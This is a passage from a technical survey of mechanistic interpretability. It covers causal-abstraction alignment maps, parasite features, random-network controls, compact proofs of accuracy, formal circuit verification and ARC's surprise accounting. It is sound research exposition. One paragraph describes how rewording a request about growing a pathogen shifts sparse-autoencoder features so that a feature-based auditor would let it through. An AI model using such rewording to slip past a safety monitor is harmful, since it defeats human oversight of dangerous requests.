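The other main task was indirect object identification. A language model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA. The models were from the Pythia series and had 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, yet non-linear maps reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on untrained models of every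 size.

An untrained model can't identify indirect objects, so the map must have supplied the ability. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

Training did affect how complex the map had to be. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers was almost perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. Training seems to put the information into a form that a simple map can use.

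### Many explanations of one small network

Limiting the maps doesn't guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation, and they searched in two directions.

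One search began with circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed. It found 85 perfect circuits. It then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that were consistent with the activations, and found 45,543 readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

The other search began with algorithms. It took two of the 56 listed for XOR and looked for groups of units that passed every interchange test. Both algorithms passed, with 159 different placements in total.

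As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Networks that learned several logic gates at once, up to four, had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

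These networks are tiny, and nobody can make such a list for a language model. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear as networks grow needs to show why.

Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. They also ask whether there has to be a single explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. An engineer who only needs to control a network can likewise use any explanation that passes the tests. But saying "the network runs this algorithm" suggests that it doesn't run a rival one, and a perfect interchange score for one algorithm is no evidence of that until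 someone has tested the rivals.

### Putnam, Searle and Chalmers

Philosophers debated this problem for physical objects long before anyone trained an alignment map. If running a program only requires a pairing between an object's successive states and the program's, then a rock runs any program, because you can pair its state at noon with the program's first state, its state a second later with the next, and so on. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 used arguments of this type to show that simple accounts of computation are trivial.

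David Chalmers answered that an object runs a program only if each part of the program's state corresponds to a separate part of the object, and those parts affect one another as the program requires. Pairing whole states of the program with whole states of the object at successive moments doesn't meet this condition.

Geiger and colleagues regard causal abstraction as a precise version of Chalmers's requirement, and the 2025 theorem as a stronger triviality argument. A lookup map also meets the causal requirement, because the network responds correctly to every swap.

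They reply that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a permitted class of translations. One of their examples is a circuit for hierarchical equality in which one part compares the first pair of objects and another computes the final answer directly from all four. No part compares the second pair alone, but that pair matches exactly when the outputs of the two parts agree, so a reversible translation produces the missing variable. However, to change one of the algorithm's variables in this circuit, an engineer may have to rewire a part so that it depends on different inputs. Many people would say that the circuit doesn't really run the algorithm.

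Geiger and colleagues accept implementation under any translation as a minimal notion of implementation, because the translation lets an engineer control the system. They add that a true claim of implementation may still explain very little, and that a good explanation should help predict what the system does in new circumstances.

This reply keeps the definition, but meeting the definition then no longer establishes most of what people expect it to. If the map is a lookup table, the engineer's control comes from the table. For most purposes, then, the claim has to specify which maps are permitted, and someone has to justify that choice.

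### What could justify a limit on the maps?

The strictest limit allows only the original units. This makes forced alignments hard to find, but it also excludes real ones, as the rotation for hierarchical equality shows.

Most researchers allow linear maps, partly because later parts of a network can easily read information available as a weighted sum, and partly because linear methods have located variables in tasks ranging from arithmetic to the game of Othello. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, but researchers have found non-linear storage in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Sutter and colleagues point out that a test that assumes linear storage can't also serve as evidence for it.

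Even linear maps can produce false results. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe how, and the loan network can reproduce the trick. Give the original network one extra hidden unit, h3 = 2d, which records the postcode and has no connection to the score. Then use these coordinates:

u = h1 + h3

v = h1 − h3

Replacing h1 and h3 with *u* = h1 + h3 and *v* = h1 − h3 is a rotation by 45 degrees, apart from a change of scale. Suppose an auditor suspects that *u* holds the postcode and that the postcode decides the outcome for people with only a job. The base input is (0,1,0,0), which gives h1 = 0 and h3 = 0, so *v* is 0. The source input is (0,1,0,1), which gives h1 = 0.2 and h3 = 2, so *u* is 2.2. The swap puts the source's *u* into the base run and leaves *v* unchanged. Then h1 is (*u* + *v*)/2 = 1.1, the score is 0.6, and the network approves.

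In ordinary use the network refuses both applicants, and the postcode never changes a decision, yet the auditor appears to have caught the lender using it. The map used a difference in h3, which the network ignores, to change h1, which does affect the score. A parasite feature is a false variable of this kind, which combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated one that changes the output.

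Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that a linear map can always join two such directions if the directions separate the inputs and outputs clearly enough, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. They then looked for the effect in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 percent accuracy. The proposed variable records whether the units digits carry a 1. For example, 27 + 64 carries a 1 and 18 + 11 doesn't, so copying the variable's value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

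Rotations alone could not align the supposed carry variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates could. When the researchers deleted those two coordinates, the model still added correctly 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 99.12 percent on average after deleting two random ones. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needs the variable, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. The researchers could also link the same carry information to changes other than 10, which no sensible account of addition predicts.

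A different response is to allow any map but penalize complexity. Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, small models that read a fact from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the fact itself, so researchers compared probes with others trained on arbitrary labels, plotted accuracy against complexity, or counted the bits needed to describe the probe. Sutter, Minder and colleagues say that this debate was never resolved, and that nobody has a principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Comparing two networks avoids part of the difficulty. If an untrained model needs an eight-layer map and the trained one needs a one-layer map, the difference reflects training, however heavily we penalize each layer.

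### Testing on new data

A lookup table should fail on inputs it doesn't contain. This suggests that testing a map on inputs not used to fit it is a better way to decide whether to accept it than examining its form.

Tests on Pythia models distinguished a real alignment from a forced one only when the test sentences used new names. The maps that reached 100 percent accuracy on untrained models were tested on new sentences, but the names in them had also appeared in the maps' training data. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, a non-linear map was still perfect and a linear one was reasonably accurate.

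Geiger and colleagues explain why this should work. Suppose a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing each pair. If the child can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we expect the child to solve it with arrows too. An algorithm that describes the child's competence must also cover such cases. Geiger and colleagues also cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict whether a language model would answer correctly when the prices in a question were given in another currency.

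Testing on new inputs doesn't expose every false alignment. The carry variable in Llama passed on held-out sums because the model does distinguish sums that carry from sums that don't. In the loan network, the false postcode variable would work for any new applicant with only a job. A map can generalise well by relying on information that the network holds but doesn't use for the task, and only examining the network itself can reveal this.

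### Random networks as a control

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Heat maps, probes, circuit searches and causal abstraction have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In the paper's demonstration, a probe used the activations of a language model with random weights to predict the sentiment of film reviews more accurately than guessing.

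The paper proposes running the same method on a network of the same design with random weights and counting only what the trained network adds to the random network's result. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

We can do this for the claim that h1 holds "income and job", using the untrained loan network from earlier. When we swap its h1 across all 256 pairs, the network agrees with the algorithm on 120 of them, or 47 percent. A network that refused everyone would agree on 144. The trained network agrees on all 256, and we didn't use a trained map to test it, so the alignment comes from its weights.

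Comparison with a randomly weighted network is a hard test for some claims and an easy one for others. Flexible maps succeed even on a random network, because it still passes on much of the information in its input. But a parasite feature may appear only in a trained network, because it needs a direction that reliably changes the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore suggests further comparisons, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained network.

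Researchers can also randomise the measuring tool. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to examine how fine-tuning changes a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a program that learns a dictionary of directions in the activations. The effect was 15.9 standard deviations from zero with the trained dictionary and 16.4 with a random one. The change is real, but detecting it didn't depend on anything the dictionary had learned. The test used only one random dictionary.

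### What a reviewer should demand

Researchers who make such a claim should name the algorithm, the layer and the permitted maps before searching, and should report how many combinations they tried. They should also test their method on networks whose algorithm is known. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes how to make such networks by training new ones, with two to six layers, to respond to interchanges as an explicit program does. A sound method should find that program in the trained network and reject a different program that gives the same outputs.

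The reviewer can then ask for these controls:

| Control | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|
| Swap coordinates that have no effect on the output | The claimed variable scores little better |
| Test rival algorithms with the same outputs and the same class of maps | A rival scores just as well |
| Repeat the search on a network with random weights | An equally simple map succeeds there |
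| Test on new content, such as new names | The accuracy falls to the level of guessing |
| Read the variable's value from its coordinates | Different values look the same |
| Delete the coordinates and run the task | The network performs as well as before |
| Change the variable through the input alone | The output doesn't change as it did after the swap |

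## Using proof length to judge how much a proof explains

Some researchers test their understanding of a network by trying to prove a general fact about it, such as that it gives the right answer 99.9 percent of the time. They do this because a proof can cover every input at once, whereas an interchange test checks a claimed algorithm on a sample of inputs.

Two proofs about a network's accuracy are always available, and neither explains anything. A brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy, but it is only a list of computation traces. The other proof shows in one line that accuracy is at least 0 percent, because accuracy is a share of the inputs. This weak guarantee is called a vacuous bound, and it holds for every network, trained or not.

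Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed judging explanations by the proofs they make possible between these extremes. Someone who understands why a network is accurate should need far fewer steps than brute force to prove that its accuracy is high.

### A shorter proof for the loan network

Suppose the lender's written policy is to approve applicants who have a steady job and either a high income or savings. The loan network follows this policy for all 16 possible applicants. Brute force proves it with 16 scores, but four are enough. None of the network's weights is negative, so an extra feature can never lower an applicant's score, and we only need to check the most extreme applicant in each group:

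| Group | Applicants | Extreme case | Score | Decision for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No job | 8 | (1,0,1,1) | −0.3 | refuse |
| Job, but no income or savings | 2 | (0,1,0,1) | −0.3 | refuse |
| Job and income | 4 | (1,1,0,0) | 0.5 | approve |
| Job and savings | 4 | (0,1,1,0) | 0.5 | approve |

The last two groups share two applicants, so the table covers all 16. The first row alone proves that the network follows the policy for at least half of the applicants, whereas running the network on one applicant proves this for only that applicant.

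Interviewed by Filan (2025) for *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross described a baseline proof that runs the network on only some of its inputs. If the network is perfectly accurate, running it on half of them proves an accuracy of at least 50 percent, and running it on three-quarters proves at least 75 percent. These proofs use no understanding of the network, so an explanation has to improve on them.

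### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible lists, about 16.8 million, few enough to test a network on every one. The team trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and the networks' accuracy averaged 99.92 percent.

Each network has one layer with a single attention head. The head gives every number in the list a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. The head then passes on information from each number in proportion to its share. A separate path carries information from the last number straight to the output.

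The researchers found a simple algorithm in the weights. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. If a list contains 39 and 40, the 40 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the 39. The last number in the list has little effect on where the head attends. The order of the list hardly matters either, since average accuracy was still 99.93 percent after the researchers deleted the part of the attention scores that depends on position. Copying was unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, and lists with nothing larger make up roughly 0.01 percent of the total.

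Each proof by Gross and colleagues has two parts. The first is a program that reads a network's weights and outputs a number. The second is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They wrote 102 proof strategies: brute force, one "cubic" strategy and 100 "sub-cubic" ones.

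### How understanding shortens the proof

The cubic proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the list (5, 12, 40, 9), it checks simpler lists such as (5, 5, 40, 9) and (12, 12, 40, 9). If the network gives the right answer for all the simpler versions of a list, it also gives the right answer for the original. Roughly speaking, this is because attention works as a weighted average, so a mixture of 5s and 12s can't distort the head's output more than the worse of the two alone. The proof also assumes the worst possible order for each list, which loses little accuracy because order hardly matters. The number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power.

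The sub-cubic proofs use more of the algorithm. Because small numbers get so little attention, these proofs can put all numbers well below the largest into one group and assume that the most harmful of them is present. They also compute the worst case separately for different parts of the network. Like bound propagation, this saves steps but can combine worst cases that never occur together.

For example, suppose two parts of a network contribute 10 and 0 points in one situation, and 0 and 10 in another. The total is always 10, but adding each part's minimum gives 0. If the second part's contribution depends mostly on the situation, the proof can move that part's average for each situation into the first part before taking minimums, which recovers the correct total. This "mean+diff trick" raised the proved accuracy of the basic sub-cubic proof from 34.9 to 70.2 percent.

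Other strategies replace exact calculations with approximations. The network's attention scores form a table with 64 rows, one for each possible last number. The last number hardly affects the scores, so the rows are nearly identical and a single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next one, can approximate the whole table. The proof then has to allow for the error in this approximation.

The table gives averages over the 151 networks. Operations and unexplained dimensions are rounded to the nearest power of 2.

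| Proof | Proved accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, approximate attention | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |
| The same, with a cheaper limit on the error | 31.6% | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
| The same, with an approximate direct path as well | 28.3% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof loses less than 5 percentage points of accuracy and takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force. Further approximations lose a lot of accuracy for small reductions in computation. In a network this small, they don't even noticeably reduce the total number of operations, partly because every proof still calculates the copying table in full. Gross and colleagues couldn't find a shortcut for that table, and they suspect this is because they don't fully understand how the network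 copies.

The cubic proof's advantage over brute force grows with the length of the list. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof guaranteed 88.4 percent accuracy in under two minutes.

### Unexplained dimensions

The last column of the table is an attempt to measure understanding directly. It shows how many numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, after accepting the structure that the proof assumes.

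Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ lists, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof splits the network into five tables. Three have 64 × 64 entries and two have 64 × 4, which totals 12,800, or about 2¹⁴. Treating the attention table as a single pattern removes most of the entries in one of the large tables.

Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, but they also tended to prove lower accuracies. Gross and colleagues identify the apparent link between more understanding and worse bounds as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Proofs that use more understanding also compress the network more, which loses detail.

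A fairer comparison keeps the type of proof fixed and varies the network. Across the 151 networks, proofs that rely on the single-pattern description of attention gave tighter bounds for the networks it fits better. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the quality of the fit accounted for about 41 percent of the variation in tightness. This is the experiment's best evidence that the tightness of a bound reflects the faithfulness of the description as well as the effort put into the proof.

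### Why small errors ruin a proof

Most explanations of a network leave out many small effects that look like noise. A proof can't assume that they cancel out.

Suppose an explanation ignores 100 units, each of which could raise or lower the score by 0.01. If the directions are random, the total change is typically about 0.1. But a proof that uses no information about the directions has to allow for all 100 units pushing the same way, which would change the score by 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the ignored units will almost certainly not overturn that lead in practice, but the proof cannot rule it out.

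Errors can also grow from layer to layer. *BlockCert* (2025), a method for certifying simplified copies of a transformer's blocks, bounds the error of the whole copy by adding up the blocks' errors, each weighted by how much later blocks could magnify it. If every block could double an error, an error of 0.01 in the first of ten blocks could reach 5.12 by the end. This bound is a plain sum only if no block can magnify an error.

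Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with a single attention head. Its attention table is the product of several matrices, each a simple pattern plus a small remainder. When the researchers allowed for the worst way the remainders could combine, the limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound on accuracy became trivial. Multiplying out the matrices would have shown that the remainders don't combine badly, but the proof was meant to avoid that calculation.

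In the interview, Gross suggested retraining networks to suppress noise that does nothing, though this doesn't help with noise from parts of the network that do useful work on other inputs. He had found no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, is more pessimistic. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes provable guarantees for large networks as unworkable in the long term, because a proof has to allow for every possible interaction between parts, including incidental ones. ARC therefore works on estimates that assume such interactions cancel out unless there is a known reason to think otherwise.

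### Adding on a clock face

The networks that find the largest number have no ReLU units outside the attention head. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers with a layer of 512 ReLU units. These networks add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59, much as 9 + 5 gives 2 on a 12-hour clock. Earlier researchers had described the ReLU layer's inputs and outputs, but had confirmed the description only by running the network on every input.

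Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral, the area under a curve. For inputs *a* and *b*, a possible answer *c* and a frequency *k*, the integral is:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π

The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct answer. Each unit contributes one thin rectangle to the area, and its weights determine the rectangle's position and width. Checking how well the rectangles cover the range can therefore bound the error for all inputs without running the network on any of them.

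For the four frequencies in the main network, this method guaranteed a relative error of at most 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency. Any bound below 1 is informative, but the actual errors were only 0.03 to 0.05. Yip and colleagues say the gap exists because they don't fully understand how the network places its rectangles, so they can't take account of errors that partly cancel.

The bound covers the integral, not the network's accuracy, and the integral is only part of the explanation. A formula based on the integral accounted for 86 percent of the variation in the network's output scores, while a rival formula accounted for 98 percent. The researchers traced the difference to a second, weaker frequency in most units, which helps when the first barely separates the right answer from the wrong ones. The bound on the integral was valid and informative, but it did not capture this second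 frequency.

### Two rival explanations and a verifier

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare explanations. Their networks receive two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects and have to output the result of applying one after the other. Two earlier teams had reached different conclusions about the algorithm that such networks use. Wu and colleagues found further structure in the weights and proposed a third explanation that includes both teams' observations.

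Their verifier takes the network's weights and a written interpretation, and works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that fits the interpretation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. Limit how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference.

A false interpretation can lower the result but can never raise it above the true accuracy. This rules out an "explanation" that just states the accuracy, which would otherwise be the shortest.

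The new account makes the idealised network so symmetrical that one run is enough to check it. Across 100 trained networks, the verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force. It proved at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of them, but its bound was 0 for about half. The researchers examined the failures and found that many of those networks did depart from the account, for example because they lacked some of the units it requires.

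Wu and colleagues also built a verifier for one of the older explanations, in which units treat certain groups of reorderings alike. Its bound was 0 percent for every network. The older explanation could still be true, and Wu and colleagues accept that its observations are correct but incomplete. There are different ways to turn an informal explanation into a calculation, and a poor choice can produce a vacuous bound even when the explanation is good. A tight bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, while a vacuous one is only weak evidence against it. Wu and colleagues think interventions can give strong evidence against an explanation but only weak evidence for it. When they repeated an earlier team's interventions on a network that the older explanation could not fit, the results still favoured that explanation.

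### Guarantees for circuits

More recent work applies verifiers to explanations of larger networks, but it proves a different property, that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's. Researchers usually test a circuit by switching off the rest of the network and trying some sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and use a verifier to check whether any input within a small distance of the chosen images could make their outputs differ by more than a set amount.

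The table compares circuits found by sampling with those found by the verifier. Circuit size is measured in units for MNIST and in filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern across an image) for the other datasets. TaxiNet is a set of runway images.

| Images | Sampled circuits that stay close to the network | Size, sampled | Size, verified | Time, sampled | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
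| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the verified circuits stay close to the network by construction, and they are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. Most of the sampled circuits matched the network on the samples but failed on inputs very near them.

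Hadad and colleagues also show that "minimal" can mean several things for a circuit. For example, a circuit might have three parts that output *y*, *x* and *x*, combined by XOR so that the two copies of *x* cancel and the result is *y*. Removing any one part breaks the circuit, so a search that removes one part at a time keeps all three, even though removing both copies of *x* would leave a smaller circuit that works. As with sets of input features, this can't happen if adding parts never breaks a working circuit, and they give conditions that ensure it never does.

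A small circuit can need a long proof. The CIFAR-10 circuits have about 19 filters, and finding and verifying each one took nearly 50 minutes. Measured by proof length, this work shows little compression, although a reader may find the circuits easier to follow than a short proof.

### Guarantees for language models

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) obtained the first formal guarantees of this type for language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.2 1B. They studied replacement networks, which researchers train to imitate part of a model using features that people can label. One type, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs a layer's activations.

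These labels can be fragile. In one example, the most active features described growing a pathogen, but when one word was replaced with a synonym, the most active features described workplace culture instead. An auditor who relied on the features would have blocked the original request and allowed the reworded one.

Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound how far the replacement could differ from the model over a whole region of activations around a sentence. For an early layer of GPT-2, the bound was below 1 for each activation, about as much as changes of wording alter the activations. The bounds were much larger in later layers. They also found actual inputs with large errors in those layers, so the larger bounds weren't due only to the verifier overestimating the error.

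Training a replacement to take the verifier's limit into account cut that limit by about 90 percent for one layer of GPT-2. Even so, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would remain among the strongest throughout the region. GPT-2 itself may be part of the cause, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21 percent of the time.

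In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify a different kind of claim, such as which words receive the most attention, over a range of inputs around an example. Their method can extend these certificates through several layers.

Ladner and Althoff's guarantees each cover a single layer. When they tried to follow a set of possible inputs through the whole model, the set became too large to be informative. They hope to join the layers by showing that everything one block can output lies within the region verified for the next. For layer 6 of GPT-2, this would require a verified region about five times as large. Nobody has used an interpretation to prove a useful accuracy for a whole language model.

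### Does a shorter proof explain more?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs because such proofs test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. But a proof's length in operations also depends on things unrelated to explanation.

Efficient programming can shorten a proof without using any knowledge of how the network finds the largest number. The five tables in the cubic proof describe any network of that design exactly, whatever it has learned, so a brute-force program could calculate them once and then look values up. On a rough count, it would need about 1,000 operations per list, or 2³⁴ in total instead of 2⁴⁷, and would prove the same 99.92 percent in about one eight-thousandth of the steps. The cubic proof is still about 500 times shorter than this brute-force proof, and this smaller factor better measures what the extra reasoning contributes.

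The accuracy a researcher can prove also depends on their skill with inequalities. The mean+diff trick doubled the proved accuracy with almost no change in the number of operations or unexplained dimensions. It works because some quantities in the network barely vary, but a researcher could know that and not think of the trick. Two people with the same understanding of a network could therefore prove very different accuracies.

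A short proof can also be opaque. The measure counts the time it takes to check a proof, not to find one. Gross sees this as an advantage if AI systems do the interpreting, because a system can't improve its score by writing plausible descriptions. He also argues that finding a reasonably short proof requires understanding. That may be true of whoever finds it, but a program could search for months and output a list of numbers that makes the check fast, without a person learning anything from it. The measure also leaves out the general argument that the bound is valid, because it is short compared with the calculation. In the cubic proof, that argument explains why a few simple lists can stand in for millions of others, which is what a reader would most want to know.

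### The choice of proof language

A proof's length depends on what counts as a step. In some proof languages, including Martin-Löf type theory, a short proof can make the checker carry out a long calculation. In such a language, the brute-force proof could be a few lines that define the network, run it on every list, and compare the total. Gross and colleagues avoid this by requiring checking time to grow in proportion to the proof's length. For languages that don't meet this requirement, they count the checker's steps instead of measuring the text.

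This removes the obvious loophole, but length still depends on the language. Kurt Gödel pointed out in 1936 that a stronger logical system can make some proofs enormously shorter. The choice of arithmetic method also matters. Wu and colleagues assume schoolbook matrix multiplication when they compare running times, and a faster method would change the comparison. Rounding is another complication, because Gross and colleagues treat the weights as exact real numbers in their proofs and leave rounding errors for later work.

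These problems matter less when the same team writes all the proofs in the same form and runs them on the same networks, as with the 102 strategies. It is then informative if one explanation gives a tighter bound than another at the same length. We can conclude little from a length alone, such as "2²¹ operations", until somebody has also tried to shorten the proof without using the explanation.

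## Scoring explanations that fall short of proof

Proofs about large networks tend to be either very long or very weak, because they have to allow for small errors that usually cancel out. ARC therefore looks for explanations that support a good estimate instead of a guarantee.

### Assuming that there is no pattern

Many facts seem to hold only because nothing special is going on. About a tenth of the known decimal digits of π are 0, as we would expect if the digits followed no pattern. ARC gives this as an example of a regularity that mathematicians can explain informally but consider out of reach of proof. To show that there is no pattern, someone has to exclude every possible one, rather than just point to an example.

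The same difficulty arises inside networks. In one image classifier, a curve-detecting neuron feeds a later curve-detecting neuron, and researchers explain the second by the weights that connect the two. This explanation is not a proof, because a third neuron could cancel the signal. Researchers assume that no such neuron exists unless somebody finds one.

ARC turns this habit into a general method. A heuristic explanation describes some structure and gives the best estimate on the assumption that there is no other. Unlike the conclusion of a valid deduction, this estimate is defeasible, meaning it can change when somebody points out more structure.

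Suppose someone wants to estimate how many of the 16 possible applicants the loan network approves. It approves applicants who have income and a job, or a job and savings. Half the applicants have any given feature, so a quarter have each pair. If the two pairs were independent, ¾ × ¾ = 9/16 of applicants would have neither, and the network would approve the other 7/16. Then somebody points out that both pairs include the job. Half the applicants have a job, and three-quarters of those have income or savings, so the estimate falls to ½ × ¾ = 6/16, which is correct.

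Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, propose a standard for such estimates. An estimator G takes a quantity Y and an argument π (here a label, not the number) and returns an estimate G(Y | π). They argue that it should not be able to predict its own errors:

G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0

An estimator that was given the information that both pairs included the job and still output 7/16 would break this rule, because it could calculate from that information that 7/16 was too high.

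ARC also produced a heuristic explanation of the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst about them. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

### Surprise accounting

ARC scores heuristic explanations in bits. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so correctly calling one coin toss carries 1 bit and calling ten in a row carries 10. The score has two parts:

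total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

An explanation's score is the sum of two parts, and a lower score is better. The first part counts the coincidences within the explanation, which are facts somebody checked in the network that could have turned out differently. The second part measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we accept the explanation.

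ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The upper and lower halves each receive all eight inputs and combine them in pairs, through seven AND and OR gates, into a single value. Some wires have NOT gates, which reverse the value. A final gate joins the two halves. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, although it looks random.

With no explanation, each output could equally well have been TRUE or FALSE, so the behaviour carries 256 bits of surprise. ARC then points out three pieces of structure:

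1. The final gate is an OR, not an AND. This costs 1 bit to notice. An OR gate gives TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each TRUE output now carries only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.
2. The NOT gates follow a pattern. Where the inputs enter, a wire in the upper half has a NOT gate exactly when its counterpart in the lower half does not, so the two carry opposite values. On later wires, either both have a NOT gate or neither does. There are 15 such pairs of wires, which cost 15 bits. If the other gates are random, the tendency to be opposite halves at each layer, from a correlation of −1 to −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the chance of TRUE from 75 to 78.125 percent.
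3. Wherever the upper half has an AND gate, the lower half has an OR gate, and the reverse. This costs 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. The lower half is now exactly the negation of the upper half, because "not (p and q)" is the same as "(not p) or (not q)". One half is always TRUE, so the final OR gate always gives TRUE.

| Structure pointed out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
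|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Only the last explanation is a proof. The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits and removes about 15.08, so it barely improves the score, but the final step depends on it. A program that searched for explanations by keeping only large improvements would miss the best one.

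The score also penalises explaining a behaviour by restating it. A list of the circuit's 256 outputs would leave nothing surprising in the behaviour, but each entry could have been FALSE, so the list itself adds 256 bits of surprise and is no better than no explanation.

### When to stop looking

A better explanation might exist even when an explanation has a low score. ARC's rule is to compare the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, also measured in bits. For example, choosing the best of 1,024 random networks applies 10 bits of optimisation. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

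The circuit's designer chose the upper half at random, copied it in negated form, and joined the halves with an OR gate. This fixed 23 choices that would otherwise have been random: seven gates, 15 wires and the final gate. The explanation also takes 23 bits, so the search can stop there. For a trained network, the amount of optimisation is harder to determine, but it can't exceed the number of bits in the weights.

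The rule determines when a lookup table is an adequate explanation. If a network has memorised the results of 1,000 coin tosses, a table of the results takes 1,000 bits and no shorter explanation exists, so ARC would accept the table. If the network has instead learned a multiplication table by a method that also works for other numbers, an explanation that describes the method may have a lower total. In that case, the lookup table is not good enough.

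### Three small networks

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, meant as test cases for researchers who hope to understand networks completely. For ARC, explaining such a network means producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance, deduced from the network's structure rather than from sample runs.

ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

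| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's explanation at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | full, at about 40 bits |
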